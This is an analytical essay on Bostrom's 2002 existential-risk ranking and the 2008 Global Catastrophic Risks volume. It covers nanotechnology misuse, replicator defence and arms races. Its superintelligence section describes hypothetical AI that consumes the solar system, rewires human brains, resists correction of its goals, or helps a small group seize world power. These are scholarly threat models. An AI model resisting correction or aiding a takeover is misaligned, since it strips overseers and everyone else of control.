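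Jacobstein, who helped write safety rules for nanotechnology, admitted that rules would not be enough. He described several controls that engineers could build into a replicator, such as sending it encrypted instructions instead of storing them inside it. But he conceded that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most such controls. He added that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective might still leave the technology to the remaining 0.01 per cent. Bostrom thought that even a single breach could be terminal if the machines could replicate in the wild.

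*Unbounding the Future* says that "the chief danger of nanotechnology isn't accidents, but abuse," mainly by governments and less by terrorists. A state with molecular manufacturing could go from a working prototype of a weapon to mass production in days. Terrorists had not destroyed a city with nerve gas, which is not difficult to make, so the book does not treat "nanoterrorism" as a primary concern while nanotechnology remains harder than that. It does predict that if anyone were free to build anything, somebody would eventually release a dangerous replicator, if only out of spite. But it anticipates warning signs, since causes tend to produce letter bombs before car bombs.

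That last argument is not very reassuring, because it depends on abuse growing in steps, each bad enough to alarm people but not bad enough to cause extinction. A self-replicating weapon could cause extinction without those smaller disasters coming first.

### Whether defenders could keep up

Bostrom cited Freitas to support ranking accidents below misuse, but Freitas was much more optimistic about defence. He concluded that vigilant monitoring would detect every scenario he examined early enough for defenders to respond.

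Freitas's main reason was the heat that replicators would release. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* estimates that building a kilogram of them from living matter would release about 100 megajoules with the designs then foreseeable. Replicators that ate the biosphere slowly enough to add only about 4°C to global temperatures would need about 20 months, and faster ones would heat the planet more and be easier to notice. Freitas also considered replicators that copied themselves every 100 seconds but kept the Earth's average surface temperature to about 27°C. They would have to slow down after converting 0.001 per cent of the biomass, and the remaining doublings would take about seven months. Much more efficient chemistry might in theory avoid this limit, but he knew of no design that could achieve it.

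An attacker might be more patient. Freitas thought the best strategy would have two phases. The machines would first multiply as stealthily as possible, then stop copying themselves and start destroying. During the first phase, defenders would have three advantages if their technology was equally good:

- They could build and position large numbers of defensive machines in advance.
- Their machines would only have to fight, while the attacker's would also have to replicate and hide.
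- Disabling a complex machine usually takes fewer resources than building one.

Once the destruction began, only the first advantage would remain fully effective. Freitas therefore wanted surveillance that would inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. This would take some 10²¹ microscopic robots, which he calculated would fit into about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts, or 0.1 per cent of the power that humanity was generating.

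Freitas's calculations for "gray dust", airborne replicators that block out the sun, show how much the defence depends on preparation. The dust could double quickly enough to darken the sky completely in two days. If sensors detected it only when sunlight had fallen by 1 per cent, defenders would have about three and a half hours before full darkness. Freitas proposed launching 88 kg of net-carrying robots from each of a million sites, roughly one per town, to sweep the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. The sweep would take longer than the warning time, but he expected the defenders to catch up because solar-powered dust cannot keep growing exponentially once it has blocked the sun. More sensitive dust monitors might also raise the alarm much earlier.

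Freitas and Bostrom disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Freitas described a world that already has infrared satellites, robot patrols and stockpiles of defensive machines, and he recommended a long research programme to create these defences. Bostrom worried about the years before those defences exist. The danger then depends on the time between the first destructive replicator and the first adequate defence, which neither could estimate.

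### Arms races between states

For the danger of war, Bostrom relied on *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a Foresight Institute conference paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing could undo the stalemate that nuclear weapons had produced. A country whose factories can reproduce themselves can keep doubling its arsenal at little cost. If one of two roughly equal rivals starts, the other must follow quickly or fall behind, so each has a reason to start first. Bostrom called this arms race instability. Once the forces are large and close to each other at sea and in space, whoever strikes first gains an advantage, which he called crisis instability.

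Gubrud expected the transition to be the most dangerous time. New weapons might disable nuclear arsenals, so governments would lose confidence in their ability to retaliate. Much of the equipment would be secret and untested, and leaders would have less time to decide whether an attack was under way. He thought it unlikely that any country would get far enough ahead to impose order on the others and prevent this. Bostrom added that the nuclear arms race had happened even though people had predicted it too.

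Gubrud took little interest in the kind of attack that opens Bostrom's entry. He considered a "genocide germ" that replicates freely and kills people with certain DNA patterns to be possible, but dangerous to its makers, probably easy to defend against, and useless against an enemy whose war machine did not depend on people. He also thought that military production fully automated by advanced AI would be as destabilizing as production by replicators, but Bostrom applied this argument only to nanotechnology.

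Bostrom's top entry combines two different dangers. One is a person who wants to kill everybody, and the other is a pair of governments that may each mainly want to be safe. The second requires only factories that can produce weapons very fast, not replicators that eat the biosphere. The entry may come first partly because it covers so much.

### When accidents and attacks overlap

Bostrom qualified his ranking. The precautions against accidents work in principle, he wrote, but circumstances may prevent people from using them. He compared nanotechnology to nuclear technology. A country could use nuclear technology only for power stations, which have no chance of destroying the planet, but in practice it may be very hard to stop people from also building weapons and starting an arms race. When large arsenals stand on hair-trigger alert, there is a significant risk of accidental war. Armed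 forces might similarly use nanotechnology in ways that carry risks no civilian engineer would accept.

A government may even increase the risk of an accident on purpose. Bostrom took this idea from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about the "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader's threat to start a suicidal war is hard to believe, but the leader can more credibly create a situation that might get out of control and leave it to the other side to back down first.

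When the people in charge decide against a safer design, neither of Bostrom's two nanotechnology entries describes the case well. Nobody wants extinction, so it is not malicious misuse, but their decision means that better engineering would not prevent it either. It is closest to the second entry on his list, nuclear holocaust, where he did not separate deliberate wars from accidental ones.

### Remedies for misuse

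Preventing accidents is mostly a job for engineers. Jacobstein proposed professional guidelines with scorecards on which researchers and companies would rate their own compliance. These would do little to prevent deliberate misuse, the top entry on Bostrom's list, because the people he feared would not fill in the scorecards. He turned instead to arms control and, as a last resort, war.

Bostrom asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory has just built a general-purpose assembler. In this scenario, dangerous replicators will clearly be much easier to make than a defence against them, and designs for the replicators may already be on the internet. Other laboratories are close behind because most of the research is public. Bostrom was confident that the technology would soon reach "rogue nations" and hate groups, and perhaps eventually lone psychopaths, and that one of them would use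 it sooner or later. He concluded that the only option would be to stop assemblers from spreading until reliable defences were in place.

Bostrom did not think the risk of misuse required a ban on assemblers. Governments would temporarily restrict their uses and monitor compliance thoroughly. If a country refused to join, the others would first try persuasion and pressure, then threats, and finally force, even if the country had attacked nobody. He argued that other countries should treat a decision to develop the technology without adequate regulation as an act of aggression, since it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. The intervention should be no larger than necessary, and it might be right to compensate the country's people afterwards. He wanted the public to debate all this in advance, because democracies find it difficult to act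 before a danger has been demonstrated, and the first demonstration of this one might kill everyone.

The case for pre-emption depends on the scenario behind it. If Freitas was right about defence, a coalition might do better to build satellites and stockpiles than to attack a country that refuses to sign. Pre-emption could also cause the war that Gubrud feared. He argued that pressure to act before a rival does helps make a nanotechnology arms race unstable, and a doctrine that permits pre-emptive strikes would give a suspicious government another reason to arm quickly. However, Bostrom presented force as a last resort for an extreme case and, like Gubrud, recommended an integrated international security system in the long run.

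Others proposed milder controls. In the Foresight Institute's chapter, Drexler and his co-authors suggested dividing nanomachines into experimental devices and approved products. Anyone could make an approved product with a limited assembler that could not copy itself or anything dangerous. Ordinary people would then have little reason to break the rules. Jacobstein warned that very strict treaties would disadvantage the countries that obeyed them and could push research underground.

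Bostrom's other main proposal was "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He wanted defences against replicators to arrive before many independent powers had the means to attack. In biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors and delay biological weapons.

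Bostrom applied the same reasoning to superintelligence. He thought it would speed up nanotechnology so much that the period of vulnerability would be shorter, whereas getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He made an exception in case people thought it important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds, which nanotechnology would make much easier. He therefore wanted superintelligence early, although he ranked a badly programmed one fourth on his list of bangs. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually.

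### What the ranking depends on

The argument assumes that molecular manufacturing is possible. If it isn't, neither nanotechnology entry belongs on the list. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley publicly denied that it was possible, in a dispute that Drexler believed he had won. Drexler was more satisfied with a 2006 review by the US National Research Council, whose committee found that properties such as error rates and speed "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". That finding falls well short of showing that the machines would work.

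Molecular manufacturing might also work even if nobody can ever make a replicator that lives on organic matter. Gray goo and the terrorist with a self-copying weapon would then drop off the list, but the arms race would remain. By 2004 Drexler had moved some way towards this view of the risks, though he still thought runaway replicators physically possible. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he called the gray goo scenario "an obsolete distraction". He also discussed a newspaper report of his view that powerful weapons that do not replicate are a far more serious danger. Doubts about replicators therefore weaken Bostrom's sixth entry more than his first.

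The people who argued that accidents were preventable had an interest in that conclusion. In *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, the Foresight Institute acknowledged that Drexler's picture of gray goo had kept many scientists from taking his proposal seriously, and anyone who wanted funding for molecular manufacturing would have welcomed reassurance about accidents. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. The same people also openly described dangers from abuse that were at least as frightening.

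The more serious doubt is whether people would use the safeguards, since Bostrom showed only that engineers could make accidents very rare. If thousands of laboratories had replicators and many were careless, accidents could become more likely than attacks, because far more people make mistakes than want to end the world. Jacobstein's own examples include both compliance and violation. American biologists followed the National Institutes of Health's rules on recombinant DNA so willingly that privately funded researchers submitted their experiments for review when they did not have to. But the international treaty against biological weapons was, in his words, "being violated on a massive scale even before the ink was dry".

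## Superintelligence in the 2002 list: mistaken goals, and human misuse under another name

The danger in Bostrom's fourth entry comes from a mistake, whereas in his top entry it comes from people who either want to destroy the world or fear a rival state. Bostrom wrote that when we create the first superintelligence, we might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind, assuming that its intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so. In his example, somebody tells it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question.

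Bostrom gave the entry only four sentences, one of which refers readers elsewhere for analysis. Under shrieks, his class of narrow posthuman futures, he discussed people who deliberately misuse a superintelligence, but none of the headings there mentions misuse.

### Subgoals and supergoals

Bostrom described the mistake in his example as elevating "a subgoal to the status of a supergoal". For the analysis he cited a text by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute who later wrote the AI chapter in the 2008 volume. Yudkowsky (2001) announced the text in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* on 18 April, two days before the start of the gathering where Bostrom first presented his list. "Friendly AI" was his name for AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes.

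The finished version of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), published that June, defined a supergoal as something a mind wants for its own sake. A mind wants a subgoal only because it expects the subgoal to lead to something else. For example, a commuter opens the car door to get into the car, gets in to drive to work, and works to make money.

A subgoal borrows all its value from the goal above it. Yudkowsky illustrated this with some arithmetic. Suppose a mind values the result of an action at 23.75 and the result of not taking it at 8.94. The action then has an advantage of 14.81. An event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to the action is worth

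0.83 × 14.81 ≈ 12.29

as a subgoal. If the mind learns something that cuts the first figure to 19, the advantage shrinks to 10.06 and the value of the subgoal to about 8.35. If the action loses its whole advantage, the subgoal is worth nothing, just as nobody bothers to open the car door once the trip is off.

Promoting a subgoal to a supergoal breaks this connection. In Yudkowsky's version of the example, the problem is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. He recalled hearing a similar version from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. People want a proof for some further reason, such as curiosity or a career, and they also care about many other things. A designer who makes the proof the machine's supergoal leaves out those reasons and other concerns. Nothing in that goal reflects that a proof needs somebody to receive it, or that the person who asked doesn't want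 it badly enough to kill six billion people.

The machine takes the whole solar system because more computing power helps with many goals. Yudkowsky called such steps "convergent subgoals", and he wanted designers to prevent one of them, the conversion of human bodies into computing material. The last few planets might add very little to the chance of finding a proof, but a machine with no other goal has no reason to give up even a tiny gain.

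The mistake is fatal only if nobody can stop the machine, which Bostrom assumed for the sake of the example. Yudkowsky argued that designers should assume it too. He wrote that a cautious accountant expects half the forecast traffic on a toll bridge, while a cautious engineer expects ten times the forecast, mostly fifteen-ton trucks. A cautious AI designer therefore assumes that the AI will become superintelligent within weeks or hours and have its own advanced nanotechnology. Yudkowsky also thought that a very fast rise was the most likely outcome, but his engineering argument does not depend on that.

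### Whether anyone would make this mistake

Yudkowsky called the solar-system disaster a "subgoal stomp" and thought it was avoidable. He described two ways it could happen. In one, an AI with the right supergoals might not look far enough ahead to realise that its plan would harm people. This did not worry him much. An AI could check how many grams of matter an action would affect and think harder about actions that would affect a lot. He also expected that a machine clever enough to rebuild the solar system would notice that doing so was unfriendly, and that researchers would see many smaller mistakes in the laboratory first.

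Alternatively, the designers might make the mathematical problem a supergoal, as in Bostrom's entry. Yudkowsky wrote that this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", but he thought subtler forms of the same error were among the more common proposals from people worried about controlling AI. They want a rule to be absolute, so they make it a supergoal. The machine then loses the reasons behind the rule, so an attempt to make an AI safer could cause the disaster.

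Later wiki entries use the name a little differently. Alignment Forum's *Subgoal Stomp* distinguishes a designer who specifies the wrong supergoal from a bug that later turns one of the AI's own subgoals into a supergoal. GreaterWrong's *Subgoal Stomp* puts the idea in more standard terms, as an instrumental value that becomes a terminal one. In Bostrom's example, the designer makes the error and the machine's goals never change.

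Yudkowsky called programmers' mistakes "nearly certain" and did not expect designers to write down perfect goals. He wanted an AI that could regard its own supergoals as possibly wrong or incomplete, and so had a reason to accept corrections. An AI that is certain of its goals has a motive to resist anyone who tries to change them.

Yudkowsky had already used Bostrom as a foil on this point in *Comparative AI disasters* (1999), where he imagined that the two men had each designed an AI, identical except for the source of its goals. Bostrom's imaginary AI starts with the goal "maximize joy" and never checks whether anything justifies it, while Yudkowsky's starts with an interim goal system. So three years before Bostrom published his list, people in these circles were already comparing AI disasters by how the machine got its goals.

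### Faulty goals that leave people alive

The entry for Bostrom's second shriek, "Flawed superintelligence", is one sentence long. The scenario has the same cause as his fourth bang, but some form of posthuman life exists afterwards.

Bostrom gave no example, but one of Yudkowsky's fits. If designers tell an AI to satisfy people as much as possible, it might take a shortcut by altering people's brains so that they feel satisfied. Nobody would have to die, and everybody would report being content, but most people would still regard this as a terrible waste of what humanity could have become.

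The two examples suggest that whether a mistaken goal leads to a bang or a shriek depends on whether the goal requires people to exist. Solving a mathematical problem doesn't, so people are only material to be used, whereas satisfying people requires that some exist, though not that they live well. Designers who have misunderstood their own instructions are unlikely to know in advance which kind of mistake they have made.

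### Where Bostrom put deliberate misuse

Bostrom's third shriek is "Repressive totalitarian global regime". He imagined an intolerant but stable world government, perhaps based on mistaken religious or ethical convictions, that decided to realise only a very small part of the good things a posthuman world could contain. He added that a small group could form such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. If the superintelligence arose suddenly and became powerful enough to take over the world, the future might reflect only the "idiosyncratic values" of its owners or designers.

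This is misuse in today's sense, and close to what researchers now call an AI-assisted seizure of power. It also requires the owners to succeed where the programmers in the fourth bang fail, by getting the machine to pursue the goals they chose in the way they meant. Any mistake is in the owners' religion or ethics, and better programming would only help them act on it.

The first shriek is a takeover by an upload, a copied human mind that has made itself superintelligent. Bostrom thought the upload might stop anyone else from uploading, so that the world would reflect the preferences of one egoist. In the worst case, he wrote, such a world would be "worse than worthless".

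Bostrom specified that a successful upload keeps the original person's values, so its selfishness comes from that person rather than from bad programming. The case is hard to describe as either misuse or misalignment, because the person who seizes power is also the machine that makes it possible.

Judging by his ranking, Bostrom thought a selfish upload was the most likely of the three named shrieks, followed by a flawed superintelligence and then a totalitarian regime. The upload and the regime both involve people who get what they want. He therefore expected trouble from advanced machine intelligence through deliberate human action as well as error, but anyone who reads only the bangs will miss this.

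Bostrom raised the subject once more in a footnote. He had recommended pursuing intelligence enhancement, information technology and surveillance as vigorously as possible, but he conceded that smarter evil people would be better at pursuing "their wicked ambitions". He added that dictators could use surveillance, just as people can use hammers to crush skulls. He still thought these technologies were well worth promoting on balance. He wanted citizens to be able to watch the agencies that watch them, but he suggested no comparable protection against evil people with enhanced minds.

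Bostrom sorted the risks by outcome, which explains why he put the tyrants among the "shrieks" but not why his headings name different kinds of things. "Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology" names an act and a technology, but "Repressive totalitarian global regime" names only a result. A reader scanning the headings for the misuse of AI won't find it.

### An agent and a tool

Alongside the fourth bang, the list could still have included an entry for somebody who builds a superintelligence to kill everyone. Bostrom did not explain why it doesn't. He may have pictured a superintelligence as an agent, whose own goals determine what happens, and a replicator as a tool, whose user determines what happens. On that view, the obvious danger with a replicator is that the wrong person gets hold of it, while the obvious danger with a superintelligence is that its makers give it the wrong goals by mistake.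 This is an interpretation, since he never drew the contrast himself.

The wording of the two entries supports this reading. In the nanotechnology entry, Bostrom described "a person of malicious intent" who has the technology and releases it. In the superintelligence entry, the machine complies with a request, and its goals lead to the disaster. In another footnote, he judged it extremely unlikely that robots of roughly human intelligence would exterminate us in a conventional war.

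Yudkowsky wrote that a toaster oven does not know it is a toaster oven and will burn bread as readily as toast it. To build a tool that nobody can misuse, engineers would have to make it aware of itself and its purpose, and it would then no longer be a tool. A Friendly AI, by contrast, would be independent of its programmers and would refuse any request from them that it would refuse from a stranger. It might work enthusiastically on defences against nanotechnology but decline to design nanotechnological weapons.

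On this view, nobody can misuse a properly built superintelligence, so the whole danger lies in building it badly. Yudkowsky reasoned this way even about rogue states. He warned that if governments outlawed AI research, a fringe group or a rogue state would probably run the leading project. His stated worry was that such people would care less about Friendliness, and he did not discuss what else they might want from the machine.

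Yudkowsky also did not expect an AI to turn against people of its own accord. He argued that selfishness and the urge to retaliate are complicated products of evolution and would not appear in a program by chance. If a machine does not develop malice by itself, any bad goals must come from the people who made it.

Those people could be malicious, however, which makes the interpretation harder to sustain. In the entry on totalitarian regimes, Bostrom treated a superintelligence much like a tool. Its owners choose its goals, and it gives them control of the world. Elsewhere he expected a superintelligence to advise us on policy, and in his remark about hammers he included enhanced intelligence among the things that people use well or badly.

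Yudkowsky also considered people who choose different goals. He imagined many AIs becoming superintelligent one after another, each founding a community with its own definition of Friendliness. Most would be good, but sooner or later one would be an aggressor and consume everyone who lacked a superintelligence for protection. He compared the process to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. This risk was one of his reasons for expecting a single Friendly superintelligence to oversee all the matter in the solar system.

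Replicators are also more than simple tools, because once a terrorist releases one, the machines feed and copy themselves without further orders. Yudkowsky distinguished goal-oriented behaviour, which even a thermostat shows, from goal-oriented thought, which requires a mental picture of the desired result. A replicator shows at most goal-oriented behaviour. People lose control of both replicators and superintelligence at the moment of release, and the main difference is how well the machine can plan afterwards.

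Motives offer a simpler explanation. Anyone who can choose a superintelligence's goals can have almost anything, and few people would choose extinction. A replicator that eats the biosphere is of little use except to someone who wants extinction. This would explain why Bostrom put the deliberate users of superintelligence among the shrieks and the deliberate users of replicators among the bangs, even if he regarded both technologies as tools. It does not explain why he left out the few who would use superintelligence to cause extinction, since he took suicidal terrorists seriously in the case of nanotechnology.

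The two explanations are compatible, and the agent-and-tool contrast fits the fourth bang better than it fits the paper as a whole. Bostrom thought a superintelligence's goals would determine the future, but he also saw that people choose those goals and might deliberately choose bad ones.

### Why he wanted superintelligence first

In his section on policy, Bostrom advised that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, to shorten the wait for defences against replicators. He proposed no programme there for learning how to give a superintelligence the right goals.

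The reasoning is easier to check with symbols, which are not in the paper. Let *a* be the chance that superintelligence causes an existential disaster if it comes first, and *n* the chance that nanotechnology does so if that comes first. Let *a′* and *n′* be the same chances when the technology comes second. Humanity gets through both with probability

(1 − a)(1 − n′) if superintelligence comes first, and

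(1 − n)(1 − a′) if nanotechnology comes first.

In these terms, Bostrom claimed that *n′* is smaller than *n* and that *a′* is about the same as *a*. If both claims are right, superintelligence should come first, however dangerous it is.

The conclusion is sensitive to the second claim. The table uses invented numbers, with *n* at 20 per cent, *n′* at 5 per cent and *a* at 30 per cent.

| | Superintelligence first | Nanotechnology first |
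|---|---|---|
| Waiting does not change the AI risk (*a′* = 30%) | 66.5% survival | 56% survival |
| Waiting halves the AI risk (*a′* = 15%) | 66.5% survival | 68% survival |

Bostrom considered how nanotechnology itself would affect the safety of superintelligence. Apart from making uploads easier, it may well do very little. But delaying superintelligence would also give people more time to work on the goal problem. His point that people must face the dangers of superintelligence eventually supports developing it early only if those dangers would be about as large later.

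Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion by a similar argument. He held that success with AI would reduce the risk from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the risk from AI, so people should tackle Friendly AI first. He also thought people handle such choices badly. A 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk of extinction, with a 5 per cent chance of facing no risk, may feel better than definitely facing a 20 per cent risk, even though the first option carries an overall risk of 85.5 per cent.

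Yudkowsky went further than Bostrom, arguing that delay would make things worse. He wrote that with more computing power, people need less skill to build an AI, but just as much to make it Friendly. Eventually any good hacker might be able to build one, or someone might build one by accident. Nanotechnology would make this happen sooner. By his figures, a one-kilogram nanocomputer could carry out 10²¹ instructions per second, about 10,000 times his upper estimate for a human brain. If he was right, *a′* is larger than *a*, and the case for developing superintelligence first is stronger than Bostrom made it.

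Yudkowsky also qualified his advice by saying that people should launch an AI that is less than ideally Friendly only if waiting would add little safety compared with the risk of a catastrophe in the meantime, such as one caused by military nanotechnology. He was optimistic that this condition would be met. He predicted that even a hurried project would spend at most a tenth as much programming effort on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, and he hoped to look back and see that the outcome had never been in doubt.

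A superintelligence can shorten the dangerous period for nanotechnology only if its goals are sound. Bostrom did not state this condition, but his advice depends on it. A superintelligence with the goals in his fourth entry would kill everyone before it could build any defences. He was therefore assuming either that people would solve the goal problem by the time the machine arrived, or that waiting would bring them no nearer to a solution.

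A way to make a superintelligence reliably do what its builders intend would remove the risks Bostrom listed as "badly programmed superintelligence" and "flawed superintelligence". But it would make a repressive global regime easier to bring about, because owners who want to rule the world need a superintelligence they can rely on in this way. Yudkowsky proposed building an AI that gives its programmers' morality no more weight than anyone else's. That works if the people who build the first superintelligence are willing to give up their advantage over everyone else. Bostrom wanted to control who had assemblers, but he did not say who should be allowed to build the first superintelligence.

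## How the 2008 volume divided risks by human intent

In 2002 Bostrom put nanotechnology and superintelligence in the same class because either could end intelligent life suddenly. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), a collection of chapters by 25 authors, separated them. It grouped dangers by whether they came from nature, from people who did not intend the harm, or from people who did.

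| Part of the book | Subjects of the chapters |
|---|---|
| II. Risks from nature | Super-volcanoes; comets and asteroids; supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, solar flares and cosmic rays |
| III. Risks from unintended consequences | Climate change; plagues and pandemics; artificial intelligence; particle accelerators; social collapse |
| IV. Risks from hostile acts | Nuclear war; nuclear terrorism; biotechnology and biosecurity; nanotechnology; totalitarianism |

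Part I contains eight chapters on background and method, including one on cognitive biases and one on insurance.

The 2008 volume groups AI with climate change and physics experiments, where nobody wants the disaster, and nanotechnology with nuclear weapons, germ warfare and tyranny. Its headings refer only to what people intend, so a superintelligence that deliberately killed everyone would still be an "unintended consequence" if its makers had not wanted it to.

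The book's wider subject probably explains the change. The editors counted a disaster as a global catastrophe if it caused 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. They excluded one that caused 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage, and set no exact threshold in between. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1919 qualifies, with at least 20 to 50 million deaths. Bostrom's four classes of 2002 exclude it because they cover only permanent losses, and humanity recovered from the pandemic.

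The editors still described a risk's severity by its outcome. They kept Bostrom's grid of scope and intensity and added a "trans-generational" level for harm to all future generations. They also suggested that the intensity scale could continue past death to "hellish" conditions, such as permanent and extreme slavery.

Torres (2019), in *Facing disaster*, calls sorting by cause the "etiological" approach and cites the 2008 volume as a rough example. For sorting by outcome, Torres cites Bostrom's later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which divided existential risks into human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. These correspond roughly to Bostrom's earlier categories of bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, with "technological maturity" in place of posthumanity. The 2013 paper mentioned molecular nanotechnology and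 machine intelligence together as sources of significant risk, and did not classify either as a matter of accident or attack. Bostrom therefore seems to have used the division by intent only to organize the 2008 volume.

### "For convenience only"

Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote that their division of risks was "for convenience only" and that assigning a risk to a category was "often fairly arbitrary". They gave three examples.

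Earthquakes are natural events, but most of the harm they do depends on where people put their cities and how they construct their buildings. If everyone lived in tents, earthquakes would do little damage. People cause nuclear explosions, but wind, temperature and rain affect where the fallout lands and whether a firestorm starts. The causes of famine have shifted over time from mostly natural to mostly human. Drought or a shortage of prey once caused most famines, whereas modern ones tend to follow market failures, wars and social breakdown.

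The earthquake and bomb examples both show that natural and human causes can be hard to separate. Only the famine example raises the question of accident or attack, and the editors did not choose between them. They wrote that famine now belongs at least as much to unintended consequences "or" to hostile acts. They did not use AI or nanotechnology as an example, although the classification of these two technologies depends more than any other in the book on guesses about what people will do with machines that do not exist yet.

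Most infectious diseases arise from nature in some sense, but the editors labelled pandemics unintended because the evolution and spread of germs depend heavily on human civilization. Germs could spread worldwide only after travel routes connected the continents, and a very contagious disease can now reach almost everywhere within days or weeks. Edwin Kilbourne, who wrote the chapter, added that people, farming and food production have become more uniform, so a single germ can exploit all of them at once.

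The same reasoning could reclassify other risks. A super-eruption would kill mainly by ruining harvests, and the editors noted that the world's grain stocks would last about two months. Larger stocks would save many lives, so human choices partly determine how deadly an eruption is. People do help create new diseases as well as spread them, whereas they play no part in causing eruptions. Still, this is a difference of degree, and the editors had just argued that earthquake risk is a "joint venture between Nature and Man".

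### Risks on both sides of the line

The two parts on human-caused risks each have a chapter on biology. Kilbourne's chapter on pandemics is under unintended consequences, but it includes a section on man-made viruses. Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba's chapter on biosecurity is under hostile acts, but it covers natural diseases and laboratory accidents as well as state weapons programmes and "bio-hackers". According to the editors, natural diseases have recently killed about a million to ten million times as many people as the other threats in that chapter combined.

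The mousepox experiment shows how loose the boundary between accidents and hostile acts was. Bostrom used it in 2002 as an example of a researcher's mistake, but in 2008 he and Cirkovic included it in their summary of hostile acts. It fits there because somebody else could copy the result on purpose, but that classifies the experiment by what a future attacker might do rather than by what happened.

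Nuclear war has its own chapter under hostile acts, even though some of the worst nuclear scares were errors. In January 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for an American missile launched from a submarine. President Boris Yeltsin had a few minutes to decide whether to fire back, and concluded that the radar was wrong. Joseph Cirincione, who wrote the chapter, used this case to show that a nuclear war could start by mistake. Nobody would have intended such a war, but governments had built the missiles to threaten each other. The chapter's placement makes much more sense if the hostile act is building the weapons rather than using them.

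Nuclear terrorists might also try to trick a state into launching a strike, which would be an attack by the terrorists and an error by the state. Even totalitarianism can begin without hostility. Bryan Caplan, who wrote the chapter on it, worried that a world government might start out democratic and degenerate later. Social collapse is an odd entry because Robin Hanson describes it in his chapter as a mechanism that multiplies the damage from other disasters, including wars and terrorist attacks, rather than as a separate cause.

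AI and nanotechnology have one chapter each, AI in Part III and nanotechnology in Part IV. The editors could have split either topic across the two parts, as they did biology, by adding a chapter on nanotechnology accidents to Part III or one on the hostile use of AI to Part IV. Readers who go by the table of contents will see AI only as a source of unintended harm and nanotechnology only as a means of deliberate harm, whatever the two chapters argue.

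People close to the editors soon grouped the subjects differently. Bostrom and Cirkovic published the book on 3 July 2008, and two weeks later the Future of Humanity Institute launched it at the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference in Oxford. The conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) uses the book's three headings and adds one for context, but it puts several subjects under different headings than the book does.

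| Subject | In the book | At the conference |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Hostile acts | Unintended consequences |
| Artificial intelligence | Unintended consequences | Unintended consequences |
| Biotechnology and biosecurity | Hostile acts | Nature |
| Influenza | Unintended consequences | Nature |
| Nuclear war | Hostile acts | Hostile acts |

The conference grouped nanotechnology and AI together again. The nanotechnology speakers, Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, had also written the book's nanotechnology chapter. Their abstract begins its list of dangers with "a fast-moving arms race leading to global war". Such a war can count as an unintended consequence, because two governments may build weapons on purpose without either wanting a war.

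The conference timetable is weak evidence of how the organizers understood the risks, because they had to fill each session and suit the speakers, and surely nobody thought that engineered viruses come from nature. But the changes support the editors' remark that they had divided the risks for convenience. If nanotechnology could move between categories within a fortnight, its place in the book is poor evidence that the editors firmly regarded it as a weapon.

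Bostrom's emphasis at the conference was closer to the book's arrangement. *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, Reason magazine's report on the opening evening, describes his talk and gives nuclear war, engineered plagues and nanotechnology arms races as examples of the biggest risks. The book places all three in its part on hostile acts, and AI is not among the examples.

### "Error or terror"

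In his foreword to the 2008 volume, the British cosmologist Martin Rees contrasted accident with attack, asking whether an interconnected society could protect itself "against error or terror" without giving up its diversity and individualism. He had already paired the two words in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, published in the United States as *Our Final Hour*, with "Terror, Error, and Environmental Disaster" in the subtitle. In that book he gave civilization a 50 per cent chance of surviving to 2100. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) lists this estimate among individual opinions that come without clear reasoning.

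In the foreword, Rees mainly distinguished harm that humanity does collectively, such as climate change and the loss of species, from harm that new technology lets individuals or small groups do. He called the collective dangers "threats without enemies". He treated "error" and "terror" as two ways the same technology could cause a disaster, rather than as separate groups of technologies. Synthetic biology, for example, might let people make lethal organisms cheaply, "on purpose, or even by mistake".

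Asking how each technology might cause harm through error and through terror avoids most of the difficulties with the book's chapters. The question has two answers for AI and two for nanotechnology, but the editors had to choose one for each because a chapter could go in only one place. Rees did not apply the question to AI. He mentioned only that a superintelligent machine might be the last invention humans need to make, and asked readers to keep their minds "at least ajar".

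Baum's *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in *Risk Analysis*, called the book's categorization of risks "fuzzy" and noted that the editors had said so themselves. He pointed out that people can reduce some natural risks and that a disaster can often result from a mixture of intended and unintended acts. He still found the scheme helpful for organizing the book.

Baum then reviewed the chapters in order and did not question their placement. He wrote that AI might destroy us or, if "Friendly", protect us from every other global catastrophe, and he described nanotechnology as a way to manufacture things, including weapons. Later in the review he grouped the two as "exotic" risks that lacked strong institutional support for research. That shared lack of support may matter more to a funder than whether a risk involves an attacker.

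### Eight questions and a total

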